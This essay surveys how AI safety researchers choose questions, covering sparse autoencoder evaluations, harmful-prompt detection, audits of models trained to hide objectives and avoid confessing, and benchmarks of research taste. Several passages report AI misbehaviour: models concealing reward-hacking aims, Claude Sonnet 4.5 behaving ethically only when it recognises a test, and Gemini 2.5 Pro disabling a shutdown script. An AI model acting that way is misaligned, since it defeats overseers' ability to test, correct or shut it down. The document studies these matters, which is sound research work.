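A researcher could reply that lowering the error is a step toward a complete account of the model's concepts. That is a legitimate purpose, but the researcher should then be able to say roughly how low the error must be to make such an account possible.

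A pilot for detection takes little work. The team can take an existing autoencoder and a few thousand labeled prompts, train both kinds of detector, and test them on a different kind of prompt. Discovery is harder to pilot because it requires many audits. If auditors normally identify 35% of hidden aims and the tool raises this to 55%, the team would need about 95 audits with the tool and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A small pilot could show only whether auditors can use the tool at all.

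### How researchers answered the original question

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged its progress by reconstruction error relative to the number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team blames this measure for significant tactical errors. It had found designs with lower error but didn't know how low the error needed to be, or what a given error implied about the method's usefulness. The dry run raises the same problem before any work begins.

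Later experiments suggest that a low error isn't even good evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

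Both results can be true partly because some directions appear far more often than others. In this setup, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can do well on average while missing most of the directions. The ones it missed were mainly rare. That is a serious weakness for a team looking for a harmful aim, which might appear only occasionally.

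Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of their components at or near random values. These handicapped versions scored almost as well as normal ones on the usual measures:

| Measure | Handicapped | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well an AI can describe the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
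| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that a high score is weak evidence of a good decomposition, but they are less damning than they look because one of the handicaps was mild. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction can satisfy that rule and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, so these autoencoders could learn a good deal.

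*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the measures themselves. At some settings, two measures gave autoencoders lower scores the longer the autoencoders were trained. When Chanin compared four similar designs, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, repeating the training with a new random starting point changed which design ranked first. Chanin also points out that a measure can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

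Repeating the training may also change the latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that how an autoencoder functions doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

### Detecting a known kind of harm

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment much like the detection pilot. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, autoencoders should already make something new possible. They chose to test this on detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful.

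The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in that request. The researchers tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms. They expected detectors built from a few latents to generalize better to these prompts, because such detectors would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

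The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Detectors that used a single latent usually did much worse. Detectors that used about 20 latents fitted the original data but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

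The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some information that the probe needed.

For a team choosing a monitor, this clearly favors the probe, but it answers less clearly whether autoencoders find the right parts. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not make detectors with few latents generalize better. Smith and colleagues had already admitted they were no longer sure it would.

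The experiment also doesn't quite address the imaginary team's question, because the harmful intent was in the users rather than the model. Smith and colleagues mention one closer result, in which Apollo Research tried to detect deceptive behavior by models and linear probes again did better than latents.

A commenter on the post added that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts, so an autoencoder that captured the model's concept would score lower. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request. This may be a better measure than agreement with human labels for a team that wants to know about a model's aims.

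Google DeepMind's team gave autoencoders lower priority. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, explained that this experiment alone would not have justified the decision. Several other attempts had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reported one of the failures and called for tests on practical tasks against strong baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that detectors built from latents don't consistently beat simpler ones under difficult conditions.

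By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned this experience into general advice. It recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective task on current models that tracks progress toward the real goal. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal, which amounts to a dry run. They should try the simplest methods first and set a time limit when exploring without a proxy task. The team's own target is two weeks.

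The advice comes with a warning that a proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on the proxy task and still miss every lie where the model doesn't write out its intention.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Anthropic ran an exercise in 2025 that comes close to the discovery question. Researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams, who weren't told the objective, then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

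Autoencoders seem to have helped, and Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries that show their value. But four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents that could start fresh on each attempt. A single agent solved the exercise in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools were key to success, as was semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning.

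Marks, who led the original exercise, later counted that exercise among the tasks where autoencoders initially seemed to be the best method but a simpler one also worked well. The simpler method here was semantic search, so an auditor with access to the training data may not need to look inside the model to find this kind of aim.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 investigations per set. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

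| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus having another AI write varied openings for text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| Plus having another AI prompt the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Plus having another AI write the beginnings of the model's replies | 51.6% |

Autoencoders added little to ordinary conversation for any type of model. The best case for them was a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 with an autoencoder. The latents pointed to AI governance, so the agent knew what to ask about. However, three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

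For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced latents about programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that testing a tool in isolation can give a misleading idea of its practical value.

These results don't settle the discovery question. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. The investigator's latents came from only 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a rare behavior. The hidden behaviors also came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that developed gradually.

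### Whether the verdict depends on the formulation

*Position* (2025) recommends using autoencoders to discover unknowns, and argues that their negative results came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Google DeepMind similarly considers autoencoders powerful for discovery, but advises anyone who already knows what to study to build a dataset for it.

The detection experiment supports this view. While examining their autoencoder's latents, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. It separated the two groups of prompts well because only the harmless group contained questions. A detector could have scored highly without learning anything about harm, so they corrected the data. The linear probe also benefited from this correction, so its better result understates what the autoencoder contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler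 methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

The 2026 results bring the two verdicts closer together. Autoencoders perform worse than a linear probe at detection. At discovery, they can produce useful clues but are often less effective than well-designed conversation. Under either formulation, the imaginary team would have good reason to start with simpler methods. It might still keep an autoencoder as a supplement, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it used latents among its tools to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

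Neither formulation covers what Marks considers the main use of interpretability. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding unexpected problems. He thinks more of it comes from overseeing a known kind of reasoning when nobody can collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might report what it believes, or what it expects the user to believe. If the two agree in every example people can label, a linear probe can't learn the difference.

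In an earlier experiment, Marks and his colleagues used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without using any data labeled by gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that such problems would often arise if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The formulation remains plausible but poorly tested, and the imaginary team left it off their list.

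### Would a more capable model score higher?

A dry run can also expose problems with safety benchmarks, standard tests that score models on safety. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new training method makes models safer. Before running the benchmark, the developer should imagine a model that is more capable but otherwise unchanged. If that model would also score higher, a better score won't show that the method worked.

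*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of models with their general capabilities and found that many of the scores rose with capability. The paper warned that developers could therefore present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Such a benchmark can still be useful for other purposes, such as helping a hospital choose a truthful chatbot. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the truthfulness came from safety research or from better general knowledge, but a developer who wants to know what its method achieved does. Suppose the developer's old model scores 60 and its new one 80, while other models as capable as the new one average 75. The method's effect is then probably closer to 5 points than to 20. Training the same model with and without the method would give a better estimate.

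Greater capability can also raise a safety score without making a model safer. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly found no misaligned behavior. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers then altered its activations to suppress this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because altering the activations might have had other effects. But the original 0% clearly did not measure how the model would behave outside the tests.

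The work on Sonnet 4.5 also shows the limits of choosing a task in advance. It began when researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a discovery but not for making one.

A low safety score can be equally misleading. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. A model with the same aims that was better at resolving conflicting instructions might have scored higher.

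AuditBench applies the same caution to benchmarks for auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models in several ways. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and received stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, most tools made the auditing agent less successful than conversation alone. Testing only the easiest type would have made several tools look more useful than they are.

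### A checklist

A team can use this list before committing serious time or money to a question. "Untested" means none of the evidence discussed so far tests whether the step helps people avoid solving the wrong problem.

| Step | What to do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Write down the decision or further work the answer will serve, who will use it, and when | Reasonable but untested |
| Objectives | List what you want from the project, assume half is missing, and try to double the list | Produces longer lists in experiments, but its effect on questions is untested |
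| Rival formulation | Have someone who prefers a different question write it down, then compare what each one assumes | Helps people solve a given problem in experiments, but is untested for choosing one |
| Exact quantity | Specify the cases, the comparison and the outcome until a clairvoyant could answer | Unclear questions are common, but the remedy is untested |
| Dry run | Write down what you would do after each result, and whether greater capability alone could produce it | Reasonable but untested |
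| Useless success | Imagine that the result is correct but nobody can use it, and explain why | Ordinary premortems have some support, but this version is untested |
| Pilot | Try the simplest competing method first, on cases unlike those used to develop it | Reasonable, and the autoencoder experiments illustrate its value |
| Early review | Ask outsiders to criticize the question before you collect data | Better ratings, perhaps because careful researchers choose it |
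| Time limit | Decide when to stop checking, and what finding would make you restate the question | Reasonable but untested |

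## How well researchers and AI models judge which safety questions to pursue

The checklist includes asking outsiders to criticize a question before the team collects data, which helps only if they can tell a promising question from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better, and how well AI models predict the researchers' choices.

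### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. They took proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship and had an AI model work out what questions might have prompted them. They discarded some of these questions and wrote others themselves, which gave them 45 prompts. The model then wrote three new proposals for each prompt.

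Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
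|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The paper's headline result is that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion and after counting only strongly confident judgments. Across all confidence levels, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Among strongly confident judgments, it rose from 59% of 76 preferences to 68% of 65, a difference that chance could easily produce.

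Discussion may instead have made people better at knowing when to be confident. The accuracy gap between strongly confident judgments and the rest grew from about 7 points before discussion (59% against 52%) to about 24 afterwards (68% against 44%). If that change is real, a team could act on the strongly confident judgments and keep checking the others. It would still have to check most comparisons, because only 18% of those made after discussion involved a strongly confident judgment.

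Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
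| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and confusing text together cause as many disagreements as different expectations about facts. A second, slower reading would resolve many of the disagreements that come from misreading or confusing text. Disagreements about how much weight to give different merits are harder to resolve by talking. In one discussion, one researcher valued a proposal as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They explained their reasons, but their rankings barely changed. They may have wanted different things from research, or they may have shared an aim and disagreed about whether simple first steps serve it.

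### How the models scored

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs. The pairs were unusually clear cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often researchers would agree on an ordinary pair. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test depends heavily on that person's views.

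Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, matching the preferred choice in 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. The published scores include no models released after July 2026, so they leave out stronger ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Even the top score is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would score about 60%. Better evidence is that more reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% on the pairs, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

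Fable 5 did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, as they did in 18 pairs. According to Baig and colleagues, it scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals came from different prompts. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have got only about four of the 18 right, which is worse than guessing. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. Hiding the prompt improved the models' scores on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points.

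Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the mistake resembles the one Kimball's statisticians made. The models judged which proposal better answered the question as worded, when they should have judged which research was more worth doing.

The comparison between models and people is also less fair than it looks. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgments. One of the paper's authors conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

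The paper also describes a small trial from December 2025, in which Baig and colleagues picked the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the first round of selection for the Anthropic fellowship. The selectors didn't know that AI had written them. One came last, and the other came 37th out of 74.

### Agreeing and being right

Nobody knows which proposals in the study were really better, so the 77% measures agreement. Suppose each pair does have a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability $a$. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

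$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

This equals 77% if $a$ is about 87% or about 13%, so researchers who were wrong about 87% of the time would agree as often as researchers who were right about 87% of the time.

Judges who share a false belief aren't independent, so they could be wrong 87% of the time, a rate that would sound absurd for independent judges. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers would probably have agreed that a project to lower reconstruction error was worthwhile before they lost faith in that metric. The ten raters in the TASTE study all came through two organizations, a research center and a fellowship program, and might similarly share assumptions.

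Some of the gap between models and researchers could come from the researchers' priorities. When asked to rate the proposals, Fable 5 usually preferred the ones it considered more important (a correlation of 0.75). The researchers' preferences were only weakly related to Fable 5's ratings of importance (0.23) and somewhat more strongly to its ratings of novelty (0.36). Fable 5 may be bad at recognizing important work, or the researchers may have given novelty more weight than it deserves.

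Carrying out a random sample of the proposals would help to tell these explanations apart, since judgments can change once ideas are tested. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which experts first rated AI-written ideas above human ones, but the gap shrank after researchers tried the ideas. But a successful experiment can still answer the wrong question. For safety proposals, it would be more informative to see whether other researchers or companies later used the results.

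### When AI does more of the research

AI agents let a research team run thousands of experiments, far more than its members could run alone. This makes the choice of question more important, because the team can waste more work on a wrong question and make more progress on a right one.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that this choice is already the main bottleneck. The essay sorts research into four categories:

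| Type of work | Example | Expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard test on a new model | Almost full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work with known methods | Designing a test for flattery | Rapid progress, perhaps slower in theory |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles output, with no larger change within 18 months |
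| Judging which directions matter | Setting a research agenda | Probably the last to be automated |

For the third type, Africa expects AI to suggest 20 possible formulations quickly, while people still have to judge which one captures the original concern. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered explicitly stated that the right precise questions hadn't been found.

Five agendas are a small sample, and Africa describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as thin. Africa also reports that some optimists don't expect AI to take over the strategic judgment. They think it may be unnecessary, because researchers could assemble enough ordinary evidence that a system is safe. The 18-month forecast runs until September 2027, so nobody can yet check it in full.

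In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping to assess whether the next is safe. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much an experiment on today's models shows about more capable ones. Another is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

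Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Agents will eventually invent their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one of these measures would affect all the research that relies on it.

A second problem arises when someone combines the results. Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies all give reassuring results. A safe model would always produce a reassuring result, and a dangerous one would produce one half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whatever the truth.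 The probability that the model is dangerous is then about 9%, even though each study could still have answered its own formal question correctly.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief that light needed a medium to travel through, until experiments and a new theory forced them to give it up. They expect the problem to be worse with AI because agents may share the same training and internal weights, and because there will be more research than people can review carefully. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

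Some evidence suggests that models share preferences about research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models by showing them the results of a machine learning paper and two possible next steps, one suggested by the paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. In 24 of 80 cases, at least four models consistently preferred the step that the paper's authors hadn't suggested. If the models had disagreed with the authors at the same overall rate but independently of each other, this would have happened in about 11 cases. The models may share a bias, or the other step may sometimes have been better.

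One response is to automate only research with a clear measure of success. Anthropic built agents that each try to fix one known alignment failure, and considers this comparatively safe because fixes are judged with an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible person. But the benchmark settles only the formal question of whether a fix passes its tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the results, states that these tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. People also chose the ten failures before the agents began work.

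### Evidence that models can choose well

The best argument against Africa's forecast is that models have improved quickly at related tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each participant decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coder carried them out for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

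These problems came with a clear score to improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. However, they also repeated four of the problems without telling two models how they would be scored. The models had to find their own proxy for success, which is part of formulating a problem. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public data resembling what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. The newer model therefore seems to have been better at choosing a proxy.

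Models have also become better at judging arguments that no experiment can settle. For Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, researchers rated 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety and other subjects. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
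2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is wrong because that premise only describes what one woman believes people ought to do. The second premise introduces the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The human raters gave the critique a score of about zero, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1. Finding the premise that introduces the moral claim is much like finding the assumption on which a research question depends.

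GPT-5 scored 0.080 on a measure of error in ranking critiques, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. An update a year later, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), combines a larger version of this dataset with two other tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, where random guessing scores 0 and the best achievable score is probably about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

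This is good evidence that models could serve as devil's advocates, but weaker evidence that they can choose a question, because someone else has already written the position and the critiques. Opus 5 scored highest on this index but did no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred. The two tests may measure different skills, or the researchers' preferences may be too inconsistent for anyone to predict.

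The *IdeaTaste* study suggests that Africa may have misidentified the bottleneck. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published through 2025, then compared the proposals with 2026 papers in the same four areas of computer science. The proposals resembled the later papers far more often in their problems and motivations than in their concrete approaches. Overall, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other.

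This pattern is the opposite of what you would expect if finding a worthwhile problem were the hardest part. But a general problem such as "make code generation more reliable" is easy to match, and Africa considers turning it into something precise enough to study the difficult step. Some of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the four areas was AI safety. Matching published work also has the same weakness as matching researchers' preferences, since a whole field can pursue the wrong problem.

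Models seem to be better at proposing research than at choosing among their own proposals. *rTaste* (2026) found this gap when it had models suggest inexpensive experiments to follow up a new paper and then judge those suggestions. Teams of AI agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent, so adding agents may not be enough to improve the choice of experiments.

Agents can also fail to adapt when a question turns out to be badly set up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reason was that the agents responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design. A good researcher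 might have restated the question at that point.

None of these experiments tests whether a model given a misstated question discovers what the person needs. A researcher could test this with cases like Kimball's, playing the engineer and revealing where the numbers came from only if the model asks. Kimball's article may be in the models' training data, so the test would need new cases from working statisticians. It would also need clients who know what they want, so it couldn't cover safety questions whose purpose or relevance researchers still dispute.
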